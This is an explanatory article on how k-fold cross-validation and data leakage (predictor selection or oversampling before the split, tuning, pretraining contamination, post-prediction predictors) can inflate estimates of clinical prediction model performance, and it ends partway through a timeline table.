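# Why k-fold cross-validation can overstate how a clinical prediction model performs on new patients

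## What k-fold cross-validation measures, and when it is unbiased

K-fold cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will perform on data outside its training set. An analyst divides a dataset into k parts and trains the model k times, each time leaving out a different part and scoring the model on it. Medical researchers use the method to estimate the accuracy of clinical prediction models, which are rules or algorithms that turn a patient's data into a diagnosis or a risk of a future outcome. The estimate can be higher than the model's later accuracy on new patients. Whether that happens depends on how the new patients' data relate to the study data, which cross-validation does not check.

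Clinical prediction models range from short regression formulas to deep neural networks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions a logistic regression for the risk of a permanent stoma after colon cancer surgery, and a deep-learning model that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms taken while the rhythm is normal. Its worked example is ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation, often with a threshold of 10%.

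Researchers usually judge such a model on two properties. One is discrimination, the extent to which patients with the outcome receive higher predicted risks than patients without it. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The curve plots the model's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women recruited for a later study, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

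The other property is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the outcome. Even a sound cross-validated AUC does not measure calibration, because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

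A model tends to do better on its training data than on new data, because fitting adapts it to the noise in the training data as well as to the real pattern. According to Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, Bradley Efron named this gap optimism in 1986. The term also means, more broadly, the amount by which any estimate of performance exceeds the model's performance on the patients it is meant for. The remedy is to fit the model on one part of the sample and test it on another, an approach Larson studied in 1931. Stone and Geisser turned cross-validation into a general method in the mid-1970s.

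### The procedure

Suppose a study has 1,000 patients and the analyst chooses ten folds.

1. The analyst assigns the patients at random to ten folds of 100.
2. The analyst sets one fold aside and fits the model to the other 900 patients.
3. That model predicts the outcomes of the 100 patients in the fold, and the analyst records how far each prediction misses.
4. The analyst repeats the two previous steps for each of the other folds, fitting the model from scratch every time.
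5. The average of the 1,000 recorded errors is the cross-validation estimate.

In symbols:

CV = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Here n is the number of patients, yᵢ is the outcome of patient i, and ŷᵢ is the prediction for patient i from the model fitted without patient i's fold. The loss L grows as the prediction gets worse. It may be the squared difference between yᵢ and ŷᵢ, or 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. When k equals n, each fold is a single patient and the procedure is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

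The AUC does not fit this formula directly, since it compares pairs of patients. Analysts either average the AUCs from each fold or combine the folds' curves point by point, as *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (Wilimitis and Walsh, 2023) describes. The paper gives five or ten as the usual number of folds. For rare outcomes it recommends stratification, which keeps the outcome rate equal across folds, because a purely random split can leave a fold with no cases.

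After cross-validation, the analyst normally discards the ten models and fits a final one to all 1,000 patients. A hospital would install this final model, which has not been tested on any new patients. The cross-validation estimate comes from the ten discarded models, each fitted to only 900 patients.

### Which error the estimate refers to

"The error of the model" can mean two things. The first is the error of the model fitted to one particular sample of 1,000 patients, averaged over all the new patients it might be used on. The second is the average of that error across the models that the same method would produce from many samples of 1,000 patients from the same population. A hospital about to install a model cares about the fitted model's error, while a researcher comparing methods may care more about the average across models.

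For linear models fitted by least squares, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved that cross-validation estimates the average error better than it estimates the fitted model's error. They assumed squared-error loss and normally distributed noise of constant variance. Under these assumptions, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, the differences between the observed outcomes and the fitted values. With the predictor values fixed, the fitted model's true error depends on the data only through the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends on the data only through the residuals. The estimate therefore gives no information about whether this model's error is above or below average. If a second dataset had the same patients' predictor values but newly drawn outcomes, cross-validation on it would estimate the first model's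 error just as well as cross-validation on the first dataset.

If the number of predictors stays fixed as the number of patients grows, the difference between the two errors becomes negligible next to ordinary sampling noise. But if the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of patients, the difference remains significant next to that noise, and the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's error shrinks towards zero. A simulation with 100 observations and 20 predictors agreed with the theory.

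The proof covers least squares, but other statisticians describe the target in similar terms for models in general. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, write that cross-validation evaluates a modelling strategy rather than one fitted model. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that users often want the error of the model they have. To estimate how one model performs, Pan and colleagues start with its results on its held-out patients, then refine the estimate using the scores of models from other random splits. In their simulations, which included the AUC, this did about as well as or better than both ordinary cross-validation and the single split.

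Using the average error in place of a particular model's error does not make the estimate systematically optimistic or pessimistic, because the average error is by definition the mean of the fitted models' errors. It does make the estimate less precise for that model.

The usual confidence intervals make that precision look better than it is. Their standard error is commonly calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the n individual errors by the square root of n. This formula assumes that the errors are independent, but they are not, because each patient is both a test case and part of the training data for the other folds. Bates and colleagues simulated datasets with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which were related to the outcome, and fitted a penalised logistic regression. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.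 The formula had underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A better formula applied to the same ten folds cannot fully correct this, because no unbiased estimate of the variance exists from a single run of cross-validation. Bates and colleagues instead repeat the procedure inside many subsets of the data, which brought the rate of misses close to 10% in many of their examples. They call this nested cross-validation, but it differs from the procedure of the same name that developers use to choose a model's settings.

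Wrongly treating folds as independent also affects comparisons between models. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues examined 210 studies from high-impact journals that compared models by testing fold-level results, and found that 97% had treated the folds as independent. In simulations with one round of ten-fold cross-validation, such tests falsely indicated a difference between models 19% of the time on average, instead of the nominal 5%. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds, a common recommendation, raised this error rate towards 100%.

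Cross-validation can also be inaccurate for the error rates within each class, which are the rates of missed cases and false alarms. Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, simulated a classifier with a single feature and 100 patients in each class. Ten-fold cross-validation corrected the optimism of the training error, but it tracked the two class-specific rates less accurately than the training error did. A small difference in cut-off between the ten models and the final one raises one rate and lowers the other, so the separate rates can change noticeably while the overall error hardly changes.

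### When the estimate is unbiased

An interval is of little use around an estimate that is systematically wrong. The theory that Lei surveys assumes that observations are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. Medical records often violate that assumption. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, replaced it with a weaker one. They require a held-out fold and the data that remain for training to have the same joint distribution as a future patient and the data that will train the model. Under this condition, cross-validation is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible studies equals the error on future patients.

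The condition concerns the joint distribution of a patient and the training data. Future patients must therefore have the same relation to the training data as the held-out patients did, not just resemble the study's patients individually. The joint distribution determines the expected loss on a patient, so if it is the same for held-out and future patients, their expected losses are equal. Averaging over the held-out patients doesn't change this. Rabinowicz and Rosset worked with squared error; Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, showed that the condition is sufficient for any loss function.

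Cross-validation can therefore be valid even when data are correlated. Patients of one hospital resemble each other in ways that the recorded predictors miss, for instance because of how its staff work or how its laboratory takes measurements. A model trained there absorbs some of this and predicts better for that hospital's patients. Held-out patients therefore give a fair picture of how the model will perform on new patients at the same hospital, provided conditions stay the same. The model loses this advantage on patients elsewhere. Rabinowicz and Rosset make the argument formally with a random intercept, a shift common to all records in a cluster, and they criticise the habit of avoiding ordinary cross-validation whenever data are correlated. If a model will only be used in the same clusters, splitting by cluster tests it on a harder task than the one it will face.

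Where the condition fails through correlation, they propose a corrected estimate:

CVc = CV + w_cv

The term w_cv is the true expected error on future patients minus the expected value of CV. For squared error and a linear model it becomes twice a difference of covariances:

w_cv = 2 × [average of Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) − Cov(ŷ₀, y₀)]

In the first covariance, yᵢ is a held-out outcome and ŷᵢ is its cross-validated prediction. In the second, y₀ is a future patient's outcome and ŷ₀ is the model's prediction for it. Both covariances hold the predictor values fixed, so they measure only the agreement between prediction and outcome that comes from something unrecorded that the patient shares with the training data. When held-out patients share more of this with the training data than future patients will, the first covariance minus the second is positive, CV underestimates error, and w_cv adds back the missing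 amount. When future patients share nothing unrecorded with the training data, the second covariance is zero and all of the first is bias.

Rabinowicz and Rosset show that the bias persists even for a regression that does not explicitly use cluster effects, because those effects still influence its estimated coefficients.

In 2025, Yuval and Rosset extended the correction from linear models with squared error to any kind of model, including deep neural networks, and to a wide class of losses. This class includes every loss for yes-or-no outcomes. Their version replaces the prediction in each covariance with a function of the prediction. For the logarithmic loss, this function is the log-odds of the predicted risk. The AUC does not fit this scheme, so they correct it approximately by correcting the false-positive and true-positive rates at each threshold and recomputing the area. To estimate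 w_cv, they simulate new outcomes from a fitted statistical model of the correlation, retrain the predictor on each simulated dataset and measure the covariance. This takes a lot of computing, though they offer shortcuts, and the estimate is only as good as the assumed form of the correlation.

The correction also assumes that each future patient comes from the same distribution of predictors and outcomes as the patients in the study. If future patients are older or sicker, or if the outcome is more common among them, neither the condition nor the corrected estimate applies. Rabinowicz and Rosset leave that case to further research.

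### The small bias in the other direction

Even with ideal data, k-fold cross-validation makes the final model look slightly worse than it is. With ten folds, each tested model learns from 90% of the patients, while the final model learns from all of them and is usually a little better as a result. Huang derived the size of this effect for linear classifiers trained to minimise a weighted misclassification rate. By that formula, ten folds overstate the error by about 7% of the gap in error between the final model and the best possible linear classifier, five folds by about 16%, and two folds by nearly 60%.

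Bates and colleagues find that this bias is negligible compared with random variation when there are few predictors and many patients. It can be appreciable when a model must select a few useful predictors from a very large number, but using more folds reduces it. The bias cannot be relied on to offset optimism, because it depends on the sample size and the learning method, not on how future patients differ from those in the study.

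### Hold-out sets and the bootstrap

Cross-validation is less common in clinical work than a single data split or the bootstrap. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review of 119 studies, found 54 that split their data once into development and test sets, 39 of them at random. A separate count in the review lists 39 studies that used the bootstrap and 19 that used cross-validation, with some studies using more than one method.

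A random hold-out set is in effect a single fold. In the version of the bootstrap that Wilimitis and Walsh describe, the analyst draws patients with replacement from the full dataset, trains the model on them, tests it on the patients not drawn, and repeats this many times. The methods differ in how much data they use for testing and how much their results vary between random divisions, but they all take test patients from the same dataset as the training patients. Because the assignment is random, test patients resemble training patients as closely as two people in the same dataset can. Van Calster and colleagues therefore group these methods under internal validation, which measures performance in the population that supplied the development data. Even a test set that a researcher set aside from the start can be a poor guide to performance at another hospital if its patients were chosen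 at random from the same records.

### Three meanings of "new patient"

Applying the condition means comparing held-out patients with future ones, so researchers first need to specify who the future patients are. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise researchers to decide what will be new when the model is in use before choosing the split. In clinical work, "new patient" has at least three meanings.

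A "new patient" may mean one who comes to the same hospital under the conditions that held during the study. Random folds imitate this case well if all of a patient's data are in the same fold and the analyst keeps the folds separate throughout the analysis.

A new patient may be one who comes to the same hospital later. Random folds mix early and late patients, so a model often trains on people treated after those it is tested on, and the training and test patients always come from the same mixture of conditions. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of a climate map. Cross-validation is unbiased when the model fills in a region's map from scattered measurements taken in the same year, but biased when it maps next year's climate, because measurements from one year share that year's conditions. Hospital admissions can similarly depend on the season or current treatment guidelines.

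A new patient may also be one at another hospital, where the equipment and referral patterns differ and the disease may be more or less common. Baygin and colleagues accept folds that mix sites if the model will serve the same mixture of sites, but not as evidence of how it will perform at a new site. Estimating that requires holding out whole sites (leave-site-out cross-validation).

A single cross-validated AUC can therefore be unbiased for one of these groups of patients and too high for another. Published claims are seldom limited to current patients at the same hospital, and a developer who hopes to sell or share a model usually intends it for the other two groups as well.

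### How the condition fails

There are four main ways that held-out patients can end up more similar to the training patients than future patients will be, or have data that contain more information about the outcome than future patients' data will.

- **Contaminated folds.** The analyst uses the whole dataset to select predictors, fill in missing values or choose between models, and divides it into folds afterwards. Information from the held-out patients has then already shaped the model, which cannot be true of a patient who has not yet arrived.
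- **Predictors unavailable at use.** The dataset contains entries that staff made after the moment at which the model is supposed to predict, such as the code for a treatment that follows the diagnosis. In a held-out record the field is full, and for a future patient it will be empty.
- **Dependence between records.** One person contributes several scans or visits, and random folds put some in training and others in testing. The model can then score well by recognising the person, which is no help with a stranger.
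- **Distribution shift.** Later patients differ from the study's patients in their predictors, in their outcomes or in the relation between the two.

Repeating the cross-validation does not reveal any of these faults. Baygin and colleagues note that the scores may agree closely across repetitions and still not measure performance on new patients, because every new set of random folds has the same flaw. The faults can also occur together. In one of their examples, a researcher rescales retinal scans using all the images and then splits them by eye, so a patient in the test fold has already contributed to the scaling and has the other eye in the training data.

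## Leakage from preparing data and choosing models before the split

Leakage means building or testing a model with information that would not be available when the model makes a prediction for a new patient. One form occurs when an analyst uses the whole dataset to fill in missing values, select predictors or choose between models before dividing it into folds.

Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, explain which steps are safe to do before the split. Taking the logarithm of a blood value treats each patient separately and estimates nothing, so an analyst can do it for everyone at the start. Replacing missing values with the average requires estimating that average, which is then part of the fitted model, just as a regression coefficient is. The analyst therefore has to estimate it from the training patients in each fold and apply it unchanged to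 the held-out patients. Any step that comes after this one also has to be done within each fold. Sauer and colleagues suspect that some analysts skip this to save time, because they have to repeat each step by hand in their software for every fold.

A step done before the split inflates the performance estimate mainly when it uses the patients' outcomes. Selecting predictors, creating artificial cases of a rare outcome and picking the best of many models all use outcomes, and each can make a useless model look good. Scaling uses only the predictors and usually changes the estimate very little.

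### Selecting predictors

In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate a study of 50 patients, 25 in each of two classes, with 5,000 predictors. The predictors are random noise, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. The analyst picks the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 patients, then uses them to cross-validate a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patient the class of the most similar training patient. The cross-validated error averages about 3%.

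A rough calculation shows that this figure is plausible. Across 50 patients, the correlation between a noise predictor and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The 100 strongest of 5,000 such predictors are the most extreme 2%, with correlations beyond about ±0.33 and an average size of about 0.38. With two classes of equal size, a correlation of 0.38 means that the predictor's average differs between the classes by 0.76 standard deviations.

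One such predictor separates the classes poorly, but 100 combined separate them very well. If the analyst reverses the sign of the negatively correlated predictors and adds up all 100, the class averages of the sum differ by about 76, while its standard deviation within each class is only about 9. A cut-off halfway between the averages is about four standard deviations from each, so almost every patient falls on the correct side. The held-out patients do too, because the analyst also used their classes to choose the predictors. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the separation less efficiently, which is consistent with an error of a few per cent.

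Selecting the predictors again in each fold, using only the training patients, removes the effect. With ten folds, the analyst ranks the 5,000 predictors using 45 patients. The top 100 again correlate strongly with the class in those 45 patients, but in the five held-out patients their correlation with the class averages zero. The expected error returns to 50%, although the estimate from a single study of this size could easily be 7 percentage points higher or lower by chance. Each fold produces a different list of predictors, but this does not matter because the estimate measures the performance of the whole procedure, including selection. The final model can use a list chosen from all 50 patients.

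In 2002, Ambroise and McLachlan re-examined gene expression results in which a rule based on only a few genes appeared to classify tissue samples without error. The earlier analyses had either tested the rule on samples also used to choose the genes or chosen the genes outside the cross-validation. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the selection inside each fold on two published datasets, the error for a small set of genes was no longer zero. Four years later, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* still listed nine publications with the same fault.

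Radiomics, which computes hundreds or thousands of measurements from each medical scan, also combines few patients with many predictors. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, ran ten-fold cross-validation on ten public radiomics datasets, once selecting predictors before the split and once selecting them inside each fold. Selecting before the split raised the best model's AUC in all ten datasets, by 0.02 to 0.15, though in two the difference could have been chance. In a lung cancer dataset with 183 patients and 1,004 predictors, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.77. In a prostate cancer dataset with 100 patients and 7,105 predictors, it rose from 0.85 to 1.00. The increase tended to be larger in datasets with fewer patients per predictor.

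A modest difference in AUC can also accompany a large clinical difference. For one combination of methods on the prostate data, moving selection inside the folds lowered the AUC by only 0.07 but raised the number of missed cases from 6 to 26 out of 80.

How much leakage inflates performance also depends on the strength of the real signal. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, used brain scans from four datasets of children and young people. Their models predicted age, a reasoning score and attention problems from the 5% of connections between brain regions that seemed most relevant. They measured performance by the correlation (r) between predicted and actual values. The table gives their results for one dataset of about 400 to 600 participants.

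| Predicted quantity | r, selection inside the folds | r, selection on all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The scans contained almost no usable information about attention problems, yet the leak made the prediction look moderately good. Across all four datasets, leaky selection raised r by 0.03 to 0.52. The effect was smallest in the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 participants, probably because leaving out one fold of so many people changes little about which connections the analyst selects. The leak also changed which connections the models used, so a researcher could draw wrong conclusions about the brain as well as about accuracy.

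Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a prominent 2017 article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. Later researchers removed the leak from its selection step and found no predictive power. The article, since retracted, had been cited 254 times. The error can be harder to notice when researchers don't explicitly rank predictors. For example, they may compare two groups across the whole dataset, notice which brain networks differ, and then build a model from those networks. Data from the held-out participants have still influenced the choice of predictors, even if the comparison appeared in a separate paper.

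### Oversampling the rare outcome

Many clinical outcomes are rare, and a classifier trained on few cases may neglect them. Oversampling adds cases until the classes are balanced, either by copying real ones or by constructing artificial ones. A widely used method, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique), takes a real case x, finds a similar case z with the same outcome, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

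x_new = x + u(z − x), where u is a random number between 0 and 1

If the analyst does this before the split, x can end up in the held-out fold and x_new in the training data. The model then trains on a near-copy of the held-out patient, labelled with the correct outcome. Artificial cases also end up in the held-out folds, where they are easy to classify because the real cases they were made from are often in the training data.

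A public dataset on preterm birth contains recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended preterm. Balancing the classes before the split requires 224 artificial preterm recordings, each built from two real ones, so a real preterm recording contributes to about 12 artificial ones on average. With ten folds, about 11 of those 12 near-copies are in the training data when the real recording is held out.

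Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies that used this dataset, many with near-perfect results. They suspected that 11 of the studies had oversampled before the split, and they rebuilt the methods of those 11, programming more than 50 types of predictor. They concluded that correct oversampling was very unlikely to have produced near-perfect results.

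They found only three studies whose evaluation seemed sound, and these had much weaker results. One reached an AUC of 0.60, and another a sensitivity of 0.68 with a specificity of 0.71. The third reported an accuracy of 0.89 on a subset of the recordings where predicting a normal birth every time would have scored 0.86.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) uses the same studies to illustrate a quicker check than rebuilding the 11 methods. The check tests whether published scores are numerically possible given the number of real cases and the stated folds.

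Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, found that oversampling before the split raised the AUC by up to 0.34 across 15 datasets, with larger increases when the outcome was rarer. As a rule of thumb, the AUC rose by about 0.10 each time the ratio of the common class to the rare one increased by one. On simulated data with random outcomes, oversampling before the split gave an AUC as high as 0.90, while the correct procedure gave about 0.5. The leak also improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes, so checking the predicted risks on the same folds would not have revealed it.

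Undersampling, which discards patients from the common class, creates no near-copies. Undersampling before the split changed the AUC by at most 0.04. Demircioğlu uses this contrast to reinterpret a study of lung metastases in thyroid cancer, which 212 of 9,738 patients had. The study resampled the data before training and reported an AUC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Demircioğlu attributes the difference to leakage, but the two methods could also produce different AUCs for other reasons.

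### Imputation, scaling and site correction

Scaling typically subtracts a predictor's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Among 100 patients, a patient whose value is two standard deviations from the mean shifts it by about 0.02 standard deviations. The shift does not depend on the patient's outcome, so it gives the model almost no information about that patient. In the oversampling study, Demircioğlu scaled all the data before the split in both versions of the analysis, citing evidence that this adds little bias.

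Imputation, the filling in of missing values, causes similarly mild leakage when the analyst uses a simple average. It is riskier when a statistical model predicts each missing value from the rest of the patient's record, including the outcome, because the filled-in value then contains some information about the outcome. Values filled in for a future patient cannot contain this information, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

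Studies that combine several hospitals often correct for differences between scanners, for instance by standardising each measurement within each site. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' experiments, fitting this correction to all participants at once changed r by no more than 0.01. Their folds mixed the sites, so the training data already contained information about each scanner.

The correction can matter more when a whole site is held out. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, predicted autism from the brain scans of 871 people at 17 sites, holding out one site at a time. Letting the held-out site's scans contribute to the correction raised the AUC by 0.031 for a random forest and 0.024 for a combination of models, but did not raise it for a graph neural network. These gains are upper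 limits on the effect of leakage, because the stricter version left the held-out site uncorrected. Rosenblatt and colleagues warn that the effect would probably be large if one site had scanned all the patients and another all the healthy controls.

A leak can also lower the estimate. When Rosenblatt and colleagues removed the influence of covariates (background variables that could distort the prediction) across all participants at once, r fell by up to 0.09. A likely reason is that the adjustment forces the remaining association with each covariate to be zero over the whole dataset. If a slight positive association remains in the training folds, the held-out fold must have a negative one, so a model that has learned the positive association will do worse on the held-out fold.

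### Choosing settings on the folds that give the estimate

Most learning methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that the analyst must choose, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of predictors to keep. Analysts usually tune these (choose them by trial) by cross-validating many combinations and keeping the one with the best score. That score is a reasonable basis for choosing, but it overestimates performance. Each score is partly luck, and picking the highest favours combinations that were lucky on these particular patients.

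Suppose 20 candidate models, each with a true accuracy of 0.70, are evaluated on 100 patients. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100), or about 0.046. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured accuracies is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The model with the highest score therefore appears to have an accuracy of about 0.786, which is 0.086 too high.

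In practice the errors are correlated, because every model is tested on the same patients and similar models make similar mistakes. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to about 0.038 when ρ = 0.8. The excess is also smaller if one candidate is clearly better than the rest, since luck then has less influence on the choice.

Varma and Simon (2006) found that cross-validation seriously overstated performance when it was used both to tune a model and to estimate its error. Choosing between types of model has the same effect. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, compared 124 variants of ten classification methods on gene-expression data, including versions of the data with shuffled class labels. They describe the effect of reporting only the best variant as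 drastic.

Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, split each of 32 radiomics datasets in half, tuned models by cross-validation on one half and tested the best one on the other. With five folds, the best settings had an average cross-validated AUC of 0.754, but models refitted with those settings averaged only 0.662 on the other half, a gap of 0.092. Using ten folds widened the gap slightly, to 0.102, while averaging over five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation with new folds reduced it to 0.062. On 110 datasets from a general machine-learning repository, the corresponding gap was only about 0.008. Those datasets had fewer predictors and stronger signals, with an average AUC of 0.89.

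A medical example with few predictors supports the same conclusion. Sauer and colleagues predicted the daily cost of palliative care from six predictors in 1,449 phases of care, using half the data for development. Automatic tuning added little optimism to the ten-fold cross-validation estimate. In the worst case, the median overstatement of R², the share of variation that a model explains, was 0.018. Some records were related, which made the comparison somewhat less clear, and Sauer and colleagues do not claim that the result would hold elsewhere.

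Sauer and colleagues are more concerned about tuning that analysts do not recognise as tuning. Someone who tries two ways of handling outliers and keeps the one with the better score has tuned the model, even without a formal search. When the researchers imitated an analyst who tries preprocessing options one after another and judges each by its fit to the training data, that fit overstated R² by up to 0.25.

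### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses an inner loop to choose the settings and an outer loop to measure performance on patients whose data played no part in that choice. With ten outer and five inner folds, it works as follows.

1. The analyst divides the patients into ten outer folds and sets one aside.
2. The analyst divides the remaining patients into five inner folds.
3. For each candidate combination of settings, the analyst runs the whole procedure on four inner folds, including imputation, scaling, oversampling and selection, and scores the result on the fifth. The analyst does this for each inner fold in turn and averages the scores.
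4. The analyst takes the combination with the best average and refits the model on all the patients in the nine remaining outer folds.
5. This model predicts the outcomes of the patients in the outer fold that was set aside, and the analyst records its score.
6. The analyst repeats steps 1 to 5 for each of the other outer folds. The average of the ten outer scores is the estimate.

To build the final model, the analyst runs the inner procedure once more on all the patients and fits the model with the selected settings. The outer scores remain the estimate of the final model's performance, and the analyst discards the inner scores.

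In Demircioğlu's radiomics comparison, nested cross-validation with five outer folds and this final refit gave an average AUC of 0.662, the same as the final model achieved on the other half of the data. Tuning on one part of the data and testing once on a held-out part was also nearly unbiased, but its results varied more.

The main drawback of nesting is computing time. With 20 candidates, the procedure above requires 10 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,010 model fits. Baygin and colleagues calculate that five settings with four values each give 1,024 combinations and require 51,210 fits. Trying 100 random combinations instead reduces the number of fits by about 90%. Baygin and colleagues consider nesting unnecessary if the analyst fixed every choice before seeing the data, or has a large independent test set and uses it only once.

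Nested cross-validation covers only the choices the analyst builds into the inner loop. Informal experiments are hard to include because, as Sauer and colleagues point out, the analyst may not remember every option tried. If the analyst changes the method after seeing a disappointing outer score and runs everything again, the outer folds also become part of the tuning.

### Pretrained models that have already seen the patients

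Many medical models start from a neural network that another team has trained on a large collection of images or text. The developer adapts this network to a clinical task and cross-validates the result. If the pretraining data included the study's patients, no fold is truly held out, because the model tested on each fold starts from a network trained on that fold's patients. Nested cross-validation does not fix this, because the developer repeats the adaptation in each fold but not the pretraining.

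Pretraining a network on the patients' scans without their outcomes is closer to scaling on the whole dataset, although a large network can retain far more about one scan than an average can. If pretraining also uses the outcomes, it is closer to leaky selection of predictors. Baygin and colleagues accept a ready-made network for extracting predictors if its developers fixed it independently of the study's outcomes. Otherwise, they advise retraining it inside each fold.

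Ubaida and colleagues trained a graph neural network to detect autism, using half of their participants. It classified those people 30.5 percentage points more accurately than the other half. From the network's predicted probabilities alone, they could identify who had been in the training half with an AUC of 0.715, higher than the network's AUC of 0.610 for detecting autism in new people. This suggests that the network had memorized some of its training data. Anyone who used it as a starting point and cross-validated on the same training participants would partly be measuring that memorization.

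Language models raise a similar problem with public test sets. Developers train them on huge amounts of web text, which can include published case reports, open medical datasets and exam questions with answers. Even if a researcher keeps the test set out of the data used to adapt a model, the model may already have been trained on those cases. One detection method, Min-K%, averages the model's log-probabilities for the least likely words in a passage. A high average suggests, but does not prove, that the passage was in the training data. Records that were not public when pretraining ended are a safer test, provided that the developer did not obtain them privately.

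### How common leakage is

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, collected reports of leakage from across the sciences. The version of their survey published in 2023 counts at least 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a count of 329 papers in the same number of fields. The survey distinguishes eight types of leakage:

- no separate test data
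- preprocessing of training and test data together
- selection of predictors on training and test data together
- duplicate records
- illegitimate predictors, such as ones that encode the outcome
- temporal leakage, in which the model trains on data from after the events it has to predict
- dependence between training and test data, for example through repeated records of one patient
- sampling bias, in which the test data do not represent the population of interest

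The survey gathers errors that other researchers had already found, so these totals do not give the proportion of studies with leakage. Narrower reviews give some idea of that proportion. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a review of 57 brain-imaging studies, ten of which may have used the whole dataset to condense their predictors before the split. Demircioğlu reviewed 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that dealt with imbalanced outcomes and found that 5 had probably resampled before the split.

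Both reviews had to say "may" or "probably" because published methods sections often leave out the order of the steps. Readers who learn only that a study used ten-fold cross-validation cannot tell whether selection and oversampling took place inside the folds. This is one reason Kapoor and other researchers developed the REFORMS reporting checklist.

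## Predictors recorded after the moment of prediction

Predictors can leak the outcome even when an analyst keeps every preparation step inside the folds. In target leakage, also called label leakage, a predictor is a consequence of the outcome or of a clinician already suspecting it. Every finished study record contains the predictor's value, but that value is missing or different when a doctor needs a prediction for a patient.

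In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) predicted which patients with COVID-19 would go to intensive care, using mechanical ventilation as one of the predictors. Ventilation usually starts only after a patient has reached intensive care. Removing this predictor lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision, the share of flagged patients who did go to intensive care, from 0.49 to 0.17.

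Sometimes the predictors define the outcome. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) describes many models that identify kidney disease from the same laboratory values that doctors use to define it. Such a model may help sort existing records, but its high AUC is not evidence that it can detect the disease early. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) describes the same fault in public autism screening datasets, where a questionnaire score determines the label and the individual answers are among the predictors.

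### The timeline of a prediction

Every clinical prediction has a moment at which the model makes it, t₀. The predictor window is the period up to t₀ from which the model takes its data, and the outcome window is the period after t₀ in which the outcome may occur. If a model predicts death in hospital 24 hours after admission, its predictor window is the first 24 hours, plus any earlier records. Its outcome window runs from hour 24 to discharge. A value is legitimate only if

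storage time of the value ≤ t₀

The storage time is when the value entered the electronic record, which may be hours or days after the event it describes.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. The table shows such an admission on the timeline, with invented times.

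| Time | Event | Usable for a prediction at hour 24? |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The patient arrives with unspecified abdominal pain | Yes |
| Hour 3 | The laboratory enters the first blood results | Yes |
| Hour 22 | A surgeon diagnoses appendicitis but files the note at hour 27 | No |
| Day 3 | Septic shock develops | No |
| Day 5 | The patient has a cardiac arrest and dies | No, this is the outcome |
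| Day 12 | Coders finalise the diagnosis codes for the whole stay | No |

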